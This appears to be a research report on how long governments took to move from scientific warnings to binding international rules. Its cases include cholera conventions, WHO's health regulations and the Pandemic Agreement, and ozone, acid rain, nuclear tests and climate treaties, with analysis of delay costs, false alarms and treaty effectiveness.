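Cholera spread through Russia into the rest of Europe around 1830, and ports quarantined ships under widely differing rules. In July 1851 France brought governments together in Paris to agree on common rules. John Snow had published evidence in 1849 that polluted water spread cholera, but few doctors accepted it. The British and Austrian delegates argued that quarantine was useless because cholera spread through the air (Torén, Lindgren and Blanc, 2026, *Adrien Proust*). The meeting produced a draft convention of 137 articles, but the convention failed. *The past and present of pandemic management* (D'Abramo, 2021) attributes the failure to the cost to trade and to a fear that governments would use quarantine arbitrarily.

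Scientific doubt explains only part of the delay. In 1866 a conference in Constantinople agreed that travellers carried cholera. This endorsed only part of Snow's case, but it is the nearest thing to a consensus warning. Filippo Pacini had described the bacterium in Florence in 1854, but hardly anyone noticed until Robert Koch found it again thirty years later. At the Rome conference of 1885, the British delegates still denied that ships could bring cholera from India, and they blocked discussion of what caused the disease. Most ships using the Suez Canal were British, so quarantine there would have cost Britain more than any other country.

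The first binding agreement, reached at Venice in 1892, was narrow. Adrien Proust proposed sorting ships at Suez into three classes: clean ships, ships that had carried cholera but had no new cases for seven days, and ships with more recent cases. Clean ships could sail on and the others had to wait. Britain blocked the plan at first but accepted it after a further meeting that year. In 1893 a conference in Dresden added a duty to report outbreaks by telegraph every week, with the place, start date, and numbers of cases and deaths.

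Governments had to ratify each of these conventions separately, and Richards complains in *The Port Health Service* that this always took years. The 1946 constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) allowed a quicker process. WHO's annual assembly of member states can adopt regulations that bind each member from a fixed date unless it objects in time.

### Rules that did not cover SARS

The first WHO regulations, adopted in 1951, covered six diseases. By 1981 they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, as *IHR amendments and the "pandemic agreement" an Israeli perspective* recounts. Doctors described the first cases of AIDS that year, but the regulations did not require anyone to report them.

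In 1988 the American biologist Joshua Lederberg warned in a medical journal that evolving microbes and fast travel left the world vulnerable to new pandemics. A committee he co-chaired at the US Institute of Medicine made the case at length in October 1992. For new diseases, 1988 is a reasonable date for the first warning and 1992 for the consensus warning, although people already knew from the 1918 influenza that pandemics happen. In May 1995, after plague in India and during an Ebola outbreak in Zaire, the World Health Assembly told WHO to revise the International Health Regulations.

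Work on revising the International Health Regulations went slowly for eight years. WHO tested a system in which countries reported groups of symptoms instead of named diseases, but the trial failed. Then SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, emerged in southern China in November 2002. Chinese officials did not report it to WHO until February 2003, and the regulations did not require them to, because SARS was not on the list of diseases that countries had to report. The disease infected about 8,000 people and killed almost 800 before health authorities contained it in July 2003. Governments adopted the revised regulations on 23 May 2005, and they entered into force on 15 June 2007, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)*, from Bahrain's Ministry of Health. Like the ozone hole before the Montreal Protocol, SARS probably sped up a process that was already under way and made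 the result stronger.

The revised regulations cover any event that could become an international emergency, whatever the cause. A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing such an event. States had until 2012 to build up the laboratories and surveillance needed to detect one. WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of experts. The notification deadline is specific enough to show when a state has missed it, but the regulations contain no penalties.

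| Danger | First warning | Consensus warning | Binding rules adopted | Years from first warning | Years from consensus warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholera | 1849 (Snow) | 1866 (Constantinople conference) | 1892 (Venice convention) | about 42 | about 25 |
| New diseases in general | 1988 (Lederberg) | 1992 (US Institute of Medicine) | 2005 (revised regulations) | about 17 | about 13 |
| COVID-19 | December 2019 (Wuhan health authorities) | January 2020 (WHO emergency declaration) | 2024 (amended regulations) | 4.4 | 4.3 |
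| COVID-19 | December 2019 | January 2020 | 2025 (Pandemic Agreement) | 5.4 | 5.3 |

The COVID-19 rows understate how long governments took to act, because the warnings of 1988 and 1992 already covered this kind of disease. Measured from 1988, the Pandemic Agreement took almost 37 years.

### Amendments and a treaty after COVID-19

In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad package of amendments to the regulations, and other countries followed with more than 300 suggestions. The Assembly adopted a much shorter set on 1 June 2024. The amendments add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee that helps countries carry out the rules but cannot enforce them. They took effect for most states on 19 September 2025, after a wait about as long as the Montreal Protocol's. The scheduled date was a year later for Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had rejected an earlier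 change that shortened the waiting period.

Eleven states, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven of them said they only needed time for their parliaments to approve the changes. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). The new US government opposed the process that its predecessor had helped to start.

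South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, points out that the Pandemic Agreement is a treaty, so it binds only the states that ratify it. Governments set up a negotiating body in December 2021 and finished the text on 16 April 2025, after 13 formal rounds, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. A committee of the World Health Assembly approved it on 19 May by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next day.

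UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025) records some of the reasons for abstaining. Russia was worried about sovereignty, Poland wanted a domestic review first, and Iran thought the text promised poorer countries too little. Any of them can still join. The United States had already given notice that it was leaving WHO and did not vote. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the Assembly that "we're not going to participate in that". Argentina also announced in 2025 that it would leave WHO.

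### The missing annex

The treaty cannot open for signature until governments agree on an annex about pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous microbes and receive a share of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. The main text says participating manufacturers would make about 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic, donating at least half of that. The annex has to set out how the system would work in practice, including through contracts.

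The dispute over access to vaccines began before COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Many developing countries faced a similar problem in 2021, when rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines.

The Africa Group, which negotiates for African states, wants countries or regions to keep control of their samples and data, and companies to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. The European Union would rather keep existing laboratories and databases and link them through common rules. The EU and other industrialised countries fear that contracts covering even the earliest research would slow it down and tempt companies to avoid the system (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The events of January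 2020 give this argument some support, because Chinese scientists put the virus's genome online and laboratories abroad had a test within days. Pakistan, speaking for its region, also appealed to speed when it replied in November 2026 that countries will share faster if they "can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

Governments meant to finish the annex by May 2026, but they missed that date and the Assembly gave them another year. Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced an agreement, although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress after the latest one, on 13 November, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Three more rounds are due between January and March. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*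 (2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports that some delegations said in September there was no reason to rush when so much was at stake.

If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, the Pandemic Agreement will still need 60 ratifications and will take effect 30 days after the last of them. WHO's tobacco convention, which needed 40 ratifications, took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, nine years after the start of the emergency that prompted it.

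### A thousandfold in thirty days

An outbreak does not wait for any of this. If each infected person passes a virus to more than one other, the number of cases grows by a constant factor in each period, and the growth is exponential. For a virus whose cases double every three days:

cases after t days = starting cases × 2^(t/3)

If infections double every three days, 100 infections become 102,400 after thirty days. A week's delay multiplies the number of infections by about 5, and two weeks' delay by about 25. Half of the 102,400 infections occur in the last three days, so an outbreak can look manageable until shortly before it overwhelms hospitals. The same would be true of any danger that doubled every few days, including a fast-moving AI threat.

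Officials also see the outbreak late. Suppose a positive test result comes ten days after infection. Infections grow about tenfold in that time, so a country that reports 100 cases already has about 1,000, even if it eventually finds them all. Growth slows once people change their behaviour or enough of them become immune, but early in an epidemic neither has happened yet.

### The lost month

Governments had a general warning just before COVID-19. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by WHO and the World Bank, published *A World at Risk*. The board described a real threat of a fast-spreading respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and warned that the world was not prepared. It could not name a virus or a date, so a finance minister could easily have put off funding its recommendations.

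Specific warnings came three months later:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the genome of the virus |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown, while WHO's emergency committee is split on whether to declare an emergency |
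| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 11 March | WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic |

D'Abramo estimates that the Chinese authorities delayed notifying WHO by two weeks. The US government used this delay to demand compensation. At WHO's request, former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf led the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. In its May 2021 report, the panel judged that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020, about a week earlier than it did.

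The panel was more troubled by what followed the declaration. It called February 2020 a lost month, in which most countries waited to see what would happen although they had enough information to act. On 30 January WHO knew of only 82 confirmed cases outside China. By 11 March it knew of about 37,000, an average of one doubling every 4.6 days. Some of this growth came from wider testing, but testing missed most infections on both dates. Many governments did not order people to stay at home until the second half of March, when they could see their own hospitals filling up.

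The 2009 swine flu pandemic may have made governments more cautious about reacting to COVID-19. In 2009 WHO declared an emergency soon after the first reports, and governments ordered large amounts of vaccine. The disease turned out milder than they had feared, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating. An official who remembered this had some reason to wait for better data in early February 2020, but with cases doubling every few days, waiting did far more harm than a false alarm would have.

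### What a week was worth

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated the harm caused by delay in the United States in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020). They used data on people's movements to model how the virus spread within and between more than 3,000 counties. By fitting the model to reported cases and deaths from 15 March to 3 May 2020, they estimated how far transmission fell in each place as people began to stay at home. They then reran the model with the same falls in transmission happening earlier.

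In the first version of the study, released in May 2020, starting one week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 of the roughly 65,000 deaths reported by 3 May, or 55% (95% interval: 46 to 62%). Starting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 54,000, or 83%.

A constant three-day doubling time would imply larger reductions, of about 80% for acting one week earlier and 96% for two. The model's figures are lower, probably in large part because the virus was spreading more slowly in many counties. They may still be too high, since the study assumes that Americans would have stayed at home just as willingly before they had seen the deaths in New York. The study also covers only the period up to 3 May. Some people who avoided infection that spring would have caught the virus later, though by then doctors had better treatments, and vaccines arrived at the end of the year.

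### Binding rules, weak compliance

Almost every country was bound by the International Health Regulations throughout, but many had never met the basic requirements. By late 2014, two years after the deadline, only 64 states had told WHO that they had the required capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks. In 2021, a WHO review committee concluded that states' failure to comply with some of their duties, particularly on preparedness, had helped turn COVID-19 into a long global emergency.

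States also broke the rules on travel. When WHO declared the emergency, it advised against restrictions on travel and trade, but dozens of countries closed their borders to travellers from China. The regulations allow stricter measures than WHO advises under certain conditions, though countries must report any that seriously disrupt international traffic, with their reasons, within 48 hours. In *Do not violate the International Health Regulations during the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020), the lawyer Roojin Habibi and colleagues wrote that at least two-thirds of the countries that closed their borders had not reported their measures to WHO.

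States complied poorly with the regulations, but it isn't clear that better compliance would have saved lives. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders early, against WHO's advice, and had very few deaths in 2020. The more damaging failure was that many governments restricted flights but did not use the extra time to expand testing or buy protective equipment at home. The regulations barely covered such domestic measures, and the Independent Panel thought the regulations did more to restrain fast action than to help it.

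A high preparedness ranking did not guarantee prompt action either. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an independent ranking of 195 countries, put the United States first and Britain second. In 2020 both had among the highest Covid-19 death rates of any rich country. The index measured resources such as laboratories and plans, but could not measure how soon leaders would decide to use them.

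Recent experience seems to have mattered more. After its 2015 outbreak of MERS, a disease related to COVID-19, South Korea changed its law so that officials could approve new tests quickly. In late January 2020, when the country had only a few COVID-19 cases, the government asked companies to develop a test, and it approved the first one on 4 February. Taiwan, which had lost dozens of people to SARS, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day WHO learned of the outbreak. Taiwan had seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020, although it is not a member of WHO.

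## How do the five records compare, and how much depends on the dates chosen?

Across the five dangers, governments took a median of about 17 years to get from the first scientific warning to a binding limit, and about 11 years from the first official endorsement of that warning. These numbers depend heavily on the starting date. For the same five agreements, the median is 87 years from the earliest scientific clue, and two and a half years from the last alarm before governments agreed. The time from a binding limit to a measured improvement does not depend on which warning date is chosen, and in most cases it was longer than the diplomacy.

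### One set of dates

| Danger | First warning | Consensus warning | First binding duty | First binding limit | Limit enters into force | Change in behaviour | Change in the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | June 1974 | Sept 1976 | March 1985 | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | Late 1980s | 2016 |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Sept 1954 | June 1956 | Aug 1963 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | Dec 1962 | 1964 |
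| Acid rain | Oct 1967 | 1977 | Nov 1979 | July 1985 | Sept 1987 | By 1985 | By 2010 |
| Climate change | Nov 1965 | 1979 | May 1992 | Dec 1997 | Feb 2005 | Not yet | Not yet |
| New infectious diseases | 1988 | 1992 | May 2005 | May 2005 | June 2007 | Unclear | Not yet |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. For pandemics, the table uses the general warnings about new diseases and the 2005 health regulations, because the Pandemic Agreement isn't open for signature yet. The table also counts the 24-hour deadline for reporting an emergency as a binding limit, although it doesn't directly limit how many people fall ill. If that deadline is excluded, only four cases have a binding limit, and the median time from first warning to binding limit drops from 17 years to about 15.

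The dates for when behaviour changed depend most on judgement. World CFC production fell for several years after 1974 but then recovered, so the table uses the later, lasting fall. The sulphur date is when emissions in the countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol had clearly dropped below those of similar countries. The table does not use 2007 for climate because world emissions were still rising then, and the climate responds only to the world total. Someone could still argue for 2007, because by then the Kyoto Protocol had probably cut emissions by about 7% in the countries with limits.

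The dates in the last column also depend on what was measured and when. The ozone date marks the first strong evidence of healing over Antarctica, although chlorine there had peaked around 2000. The 2010 date for acid rain comes from comparing Swedish lakes in 1990 and 2010, so the lakes may have improved measurably some years before 2010.

### The intervals

Subtracting these dates gives the following intervals in years. The medians and ranges were calculated for this report from the table above.

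| Interval | Ozone | Nuclear tests | Acid rain | Climate | New diseases | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning to duty | 10.7 | 8.9 | 12.1 | 26.5 | about 17 | 12 | 9–27 |
| First warning to limit | 13.2 | 8.9 | 17.7 | 32.1 | about 17 | 17 | 9–32 |
| Consensus warning to duty | 8.5 | 7.1 | about 2 | about 13 | about 13 | 8.5 | 2–13 |
| Consensus warning to limit | 11.0 | 7.1 | about 8 | about 18 | about 13 | 11 | 7–18 |
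| Limit to entry into force | 1.3 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.2–7.2 |

Five cases are very few, and the range is more informative than the median. Suppose the five were a random sample of all shared dangers. Each would have an even chance of falling below the true median, so the chance that all five fall on the same side of it is:

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16

The true median would then lie between 9 and 32 years with a probability of 15/16, or about 94%. Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because nobody drew these cases at random.

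The five records also differ in how long each stage took. Counting from the first warning, binding action took a fairly similar time for acid rain (18 years) and ozone (13 years). But it took about ten years for an official body to endorse the warning about acid rain, compared with two for ozone. Counting from the consensus warning, action came faster on acid rain than on ozone.

It is harder to date when the danger itself eased, because no improvement has yet been measured for climate or new diseases. After the first binding limit, the danger took about one year to ease for nuclear fallout, up to 25 for acid rain and 29 for ozone. Climate has already taken 29 years and new diseases 21. However long those two eventually take, the median will be between 25 and 29 years, because it depends only on the middle value. So most of the delay came after governments had agreed on a limit, except with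 fallout, which stops building up soon after the explosions stop.

### Other start dates

The next table keeps the first binding limit as the end point and changes only the start.

| Start of the count | Ozone | Nuclear tests | Acid rain | Climate | New diseases | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest clue | 13 (Molina and Rowland, 1974) | 36 (X-rays found to cause mutations, 1927) | 133 (Smith, 1852) | 101 (Arrhenius, 1896) | 87 (influenza, 1918) | 87 |
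| First warning | 13 | 9 | 18 | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| Consensus warning | 11 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 13 | 11 |
| Last alarm | 2.3 (ozone hole paper, 1985) | 0.8 (Cuban missile crisis, 1962) | 5 (Ulrich, 1980) | 7.3 (first IPCC assessment, 1990) | 2.5 (SARS, 2002) | 2.5 |

A reader could cite the top row to show that governments are hopelessly slow, or the bottom row to show that they act quickly in a crisis. The intervals also depend on the end point chosen. The 1992 climate convention came 13 years after the Charney report and 96 years after Arrhenius, but it contained no binding limits. For ozone, counting until the limits were strict enough to solve the problem gives 18 years instead of 13.

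The top row is the easiest to dismiss, because a politician who read these papers when they came out would have found nothing to act on. Arrhenius expected warming to be pleasant, and there were no nuclear weapons to test in 1927.

In four of the five cases in the bottom row, governments were already at work when the alarm came. They had called for a CFC protocol two months before the paper on the ozone hole appeared. The nuclear powers had been negotiating for four years when the missile crisis began. Ulrich's warning about forests came the year after the Geneva convention, and WHO had been revising its regulations for seven years when SARS emerged. An interval of two or three years therefore measures how long governments took to finish work already under way, and would badly underestimate the time needed for a danger on which no talks had begun.

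The ranking of the cases also varies from row to row. Nuclear tests were fastest in three of the four rows and ozone in the other. Climate was slowest in three and acid rain in one. Climate took longer than both ozone and nuclear tests in every row, but this depends on which alarm counts as the last. If the count starts from the IPCC's 1995 finding of a human influence on the climate, Kyoto took two years, slightly less than Montreal took after the ozone hole paper.

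Two results don't depend on which warning the count starts from. Entry into force took about two years or less in every case except the Kyoto Protocol. After the first binding limit, measurable recovery took 29 years for ozone and up to 25 for acid rain. If the count starts from the first warning, recovery took longer than the wait for the limit for both, but if it starts in 1852, that is no longer true for acid rain.

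### Less famous dangers

These five dangers are famous, and four of them led to treaties on the harm itself within a lifetime, so this selection could easily make governments look faster than they usually are. A danger that never led to a treaty has no treaty date, so it drops out of any comparison like this one.

Mercury took much longer. Japanese officials acknowledged a mysterious disease in the city of Minamata in 1956, and researchers at Kumamoto University traced it to mercury in 1959. The Japanese government did not blame waste from a factory until 1968, according to Andersen and Clubb in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*. Governments adopted the global mercury convention in October 2013, 54 years after the researchers' finding and 45 after the government's statement.

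Persistent organic pollutants, such as the pesticide DDT and the industrial chemicals called PCBs, break down very slowly and build up in body fat. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* made the case against DDT in 1962. Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention, which restricts both DDT and PCBs, 39 years later, in May 2001. The gap is 64 years if counted from animal tests on PCBs in 1937, which the European Environment Agency says people might have taken as more of a warning.

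Plastic pollution still has no treaty of its own. In 1972 biologists reported plastic particles floating in the Sargasso Sea and, later that year, in the guts of fish. A shipping agreement has banned ships from dumping plastic since 1988, but most plastic in the sea comes from land. CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reports that work on a broader treaty began in 2022 with a two-year timeline. The talks collapsed in Geneva in August 2025.

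Countries mainly disagree about whether the treaty should limit plastic production. About 100 countries want it to address the growth of production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. The chair, Julio Cordano, has written an informal guide to help the two sides agree. Its latest version, from December 2026, includes optional wording that would leave production out of the treaty. Campaigners had already complained that an earlier version diluted key measures, as SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026) notes. Formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027. A deal there would come about 55 years after the first warning.

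Adding these three to the five main cases gives eight intervals from a first warning to a binding limit: 9, 13, 17, 18, 32, 39, 54 and at least 54 years. The median rises from 17 to 25 years. European and North American governments had already signed regional protocols on mercury and persistent pollutants in 1998. If those counted as the end points, both intervals would still be longer than 32 years, so the median would not change.

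Eight cases are still a tiny share of the 1,998 environmental treaties, signed between 1868 and 2015, in the database that *What does Network Analysis teach us about International Environmental Cooperation?* (2021) draws on. Many of these treaties deal with something as limited as one river or one fish stock, and governments may have settled some of them quickly without anyone outside noticing. Famous cases may therefore be unusually hard ones, which would bias the median upwards. A random sample of treaties would help, but the study had to discard 1,411 of the 1,998 because important dates, such as ratification or entry into force, were missing. Even a complete list of treaties would leave out the dangers that governments never addressed with a treaty.

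### Do treaties achieve their aims?

A treaty may enter into force quickly and still change nothing. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic review of the evidence on whether treaties have an effect. They looked for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties between more than two countries, and analysed 224. More than 250,000 treaties exist, so researchers have evaluated only a small fraction of them.

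The studies measured very different things, from emissions to child labour. To combine them, the review converted each result into a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is, so a Z of about 2 or more means that chance alone would rarely produce the result. The review then averaged these scores across six fields. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance had consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. The studies associated the Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments gained credit for signing it and faced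 few consequences for breaking it.

The review also found that, outside trade and finance, treaties that could punish members, for example with financial sanctions or expulsion, tended to work better. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by larger groups of countries seemed to achieve less, possibly because negotiators weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

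The summary's title is stronger than its evidence. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", which are very different things. The Z-statistic adds to the problem because it mixes the size of an effect with the precision of the study. A treaty that cuts emissions by 20% with a standard error of 10 points has a Z of 2, and so does one that cuts them by 2% with a standard error of 1 point. A real but modest effect can also produce a low Z because few countries took part.

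The Montreal Protocol, like the Paris Agreement, has too few non-members to form a good comparison group. The case for its success rests mostly on atmospheric measurements and models of a world without it, and a review of statistical comparisons between countries can easily miss that kind of evidence. The finding about punishment is also open to doubt, because governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

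The review found that studies reported larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from ratification or entry into force. This fits the five records rather well. The United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing in the atmosphere before their treaty took force, and sulphur emissions in the ratifying countries had fallen by the time the Helsinki Protocol was signed. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiations may persuade governments to change. But governments may also sign treaties when they are already doing what the text requires, and the timing alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

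### The cost of waiting and of false alarms

Delay matters because of the harm done in the meantime, and the *Late lessons* volumes contain some attempts to measure that harm, most clearly for asbestos. Britain introduced its first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, 33 years after the British factory inspector's warning of 1898. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* recounts that the authorities brought only two prosecutions in the next 37 years, and cites a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths in the European Union over about 35 years. A Dutch estimate, quoted in IBAS's *The Precautionary Principle*, suggests that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs.

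Asbestos also shows why waiting for proof can be harmful. Mesothelioma, the cancer most closely linked to it, appears about 40 years after exposure on average. Factories gradually reduced dust in the meantime, so the workers who were falling ill had breathed the dustier air of decades earlier. Companies could always argue that the new conditions were safe, and nobody could test that claim for another few decades.

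The estimated cost of delay depends as much on the assumptions used as on the dates chosen. Until the 1970s petrol contained about a gram of lead per litre, which lowered children's IQ and therefore their later earnings. Andersen and Clubb put the damage at €1.50 per gram of lead emitted in urban areas, and calculate that it cost European countries 4 to 6% of their economic output each year. Their estimate assumes a discount rate of 1.4%, meaning that income counts for 1.4% less for each year further in the future it is earned. The estimated damage per gram was 8 cents in 1983 prices in an American study with a 10% rate, and €5.90 in a European study with no discounting.

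Acting on warnings that turn out to be wrong also has downsides. The agency's first volume had no such cases, so Hansen and Tickner looked for some for the second. Their paper, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 examples that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. They counted a false alarm as genuine only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist.

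Only four of the 88 passed: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. The harm was mainly economic, although the response to swine flu also led to some deaths. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, which two books had dismissed as little or no threat to American forests and lakes. The evidence on another third was still unsettled, and the rest failed for other reasons.

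Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that an earlier publication of the same count used criteria that label many highly uncertain risks as real, for example when no safe level of exposure is known or when a statistical link might not be causal. With criteria like these, a researcher could find few false alarms even if there were many. The objection seems strongest for the "real" cases that rest on disputed links, and weaker for acid rain, where a US government programme found damage to high-altitude forests.

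Even if the count is right, four out of 88 is not the rate at which scientific warnings prove false, because the 88 came from critics' lists of alleged overreactions and most warnings never appear on such lists. The definition also leaves out every alarm that regulators ignored, such as the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles vaccine causes autism. Governments that waited in those cases were right. Estimating how often waiting is the better choice would require a list of warnings compiled when scientists first made them, before anyone knew which were true.

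## What has made binding action come sooner?

Governments agreed to limit atmospheric nuclear tests nine years after the first warning about fallout, but took 32 years to agree on limits for greenhouse gases. Researchers have explained such differences by scientific agreement, cheap substitutes, national self-interest, the number of states involved and how easily cheating can be detected. Each explanation fits some of the five cases but not all. Self-interest seems to explain the most, since governments usually acted sooner when a treaty placed little burden on the most powerful of them. In crises, governments have made binding law within weeks or months, but they did so through existing institutions and on terms the great powers could accept.

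### Scientific agreement

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas credited the ozone rules partly to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share a view of what causes a problem and what to do about it. He argued that atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials gathered the evidence on CFCs, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both to form their policies. He thought this affected when the rules came. But a chart of the network's members, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, alongside scientists such as Molina, Rowland and Farman. A group that includes a treaty's negotiators will influence the treaty whether or not scientists agree.

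Scientists did not fully agree about ozone loss when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Benedick calls science "the indispensable element" in the protocol's success but also says that it was still speculative during the talks. The models' predictions kept changing, and measurements had not yet shown the expected loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, points out that perhaps the most important report on long-term ozone loss came out in 1988, after the signing. Governments already had good reason to worry, because a 1986 assessment by NASA and WMO had concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses.

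Acid rain fits the theory better. Governments signed the Geneva convention about two years after the OECD study, and shared measurements helped overcome Britain's objections. Climate change is the clearest exception. The US National Academy of Sciences' main estimate from 1979 still stands, yet governments took another 18 years to agree on binding limits. Scientific agreement probably helped get each danger onto the agenda, but it had much less effect on how soon governments accepted limits.

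### Substitutes and the firms that sold them

Five chemical companies in four countries dominated the production of CFCs, so the decisions of a few companies mattered a great deal. DuPont, the largest, at first dismissed the ozone theory, which a senior executive called "purely speculative" before a US Senate panel. But in 1986 the company publicly supported an international limit. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses several possible motives in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). CFCs were not especially profitable and were bad for DuPont's reputation, and American producers probably expected to do well from selling replacements, since a worldwide treaty would create a market for them.

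The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. American companies complained that this gave European rivals an unfair advantage, so they had a reason to want the same rules everywhere. The British company ICI, which exported large amounts of CFCs, had no such reason, and the British government took its side and opposed strong controls. By 1990 ICI also expected to profit from substitutes, and the European Community was asking for a complete phase-out.

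It is hard to tell whether substitutes led to regulation or regulation led to substitutes. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) accepts that governments pushed companies to innovate, but argues that the usual account neglects the power companies had because they controlled the technology. Both probably happened in turn. The spray-can ban encouraged the search for alternatives, and the prospect of finding them made a treaty easier to accept.

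The 1963 test ban fits this explanation well, because the superpowers could replace atmospheric tests with underground ones. This let them stop spreading fallout while continuing to develop weapons. Climate change again doesn't fit, at least in recent years, because governments have not replaced Kyoto's expired limits even though solar and wind power have become cheap. One reason is that fossil fuels have far more uses than CFCs did. They heat homes, move goods and make steel, and solar panels cannot yet do all of this cheaply.

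Grundmann therefore calls ozone loss a "tame" problem, which has a recognisable solution, and climate change a "wicked" one, which governments can manage but never permanently solve. The distinction has some merit, but ozone loss seemed harder to solve at the time than it does in hindsight. Benedick recalls that during the talks few observers thought strong controls were possible, because companies used CFCs in thousands of products, from refrigerators to electronics.

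### What a treaty costs each country

Sunstein argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol mainly because of their expected costs and benefits for Americans. The table gives the estimates Sunstein uses, in billions of dollars. The ozone figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency, by way of the economist Scott Barrett, and the climate figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

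| For the United States | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits if all parties comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefits if it acts alone | 1,373 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |

On these figures, each dollar spent under Montreal would bring Americans about $170 in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths, compared with less than four cents under Kyoto. Kyoto's benefits were small partly because it set no emissions limits for China, India and other developing countries. Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

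Economists often describe shared dangers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by doing nothing, whatever the others do, although all of them would gain if they all acted. For a single country, this requires:

benefit from acting alone < cost < benefit if everyone acts

Neither treaty met this condition for the United States. Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the country even if nobody else did, because the benefits (1,373) far exceeded the costs (21). Kyoto would have cost it far more (325) than it gained (12), even if everyone complied, but Sunstein thinks a better climate treaty that included developing countries would benefit the world as a whole.

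The estimates are less reliable than the table suggests. The figure for American benefits from Montreal is about three times Sunstein's rough world total of $1.1 trillion, which builds on a Canadian study, partly because the American estimate counts deaths up to 2165 while the world estimate stops at 2060. For Kyoto, Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates of the American cost ranged from $91 billion with worldwide trading of allowances to $852 billion without effective trading. The Clinton administration expected the average family's energy bill to rise by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the annual cost per household at $2,700. Daniel Magraw, commenting on a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, called cost-benefit analysis unreliable for such decisions and thought the comparison played down major differences between the two problems.

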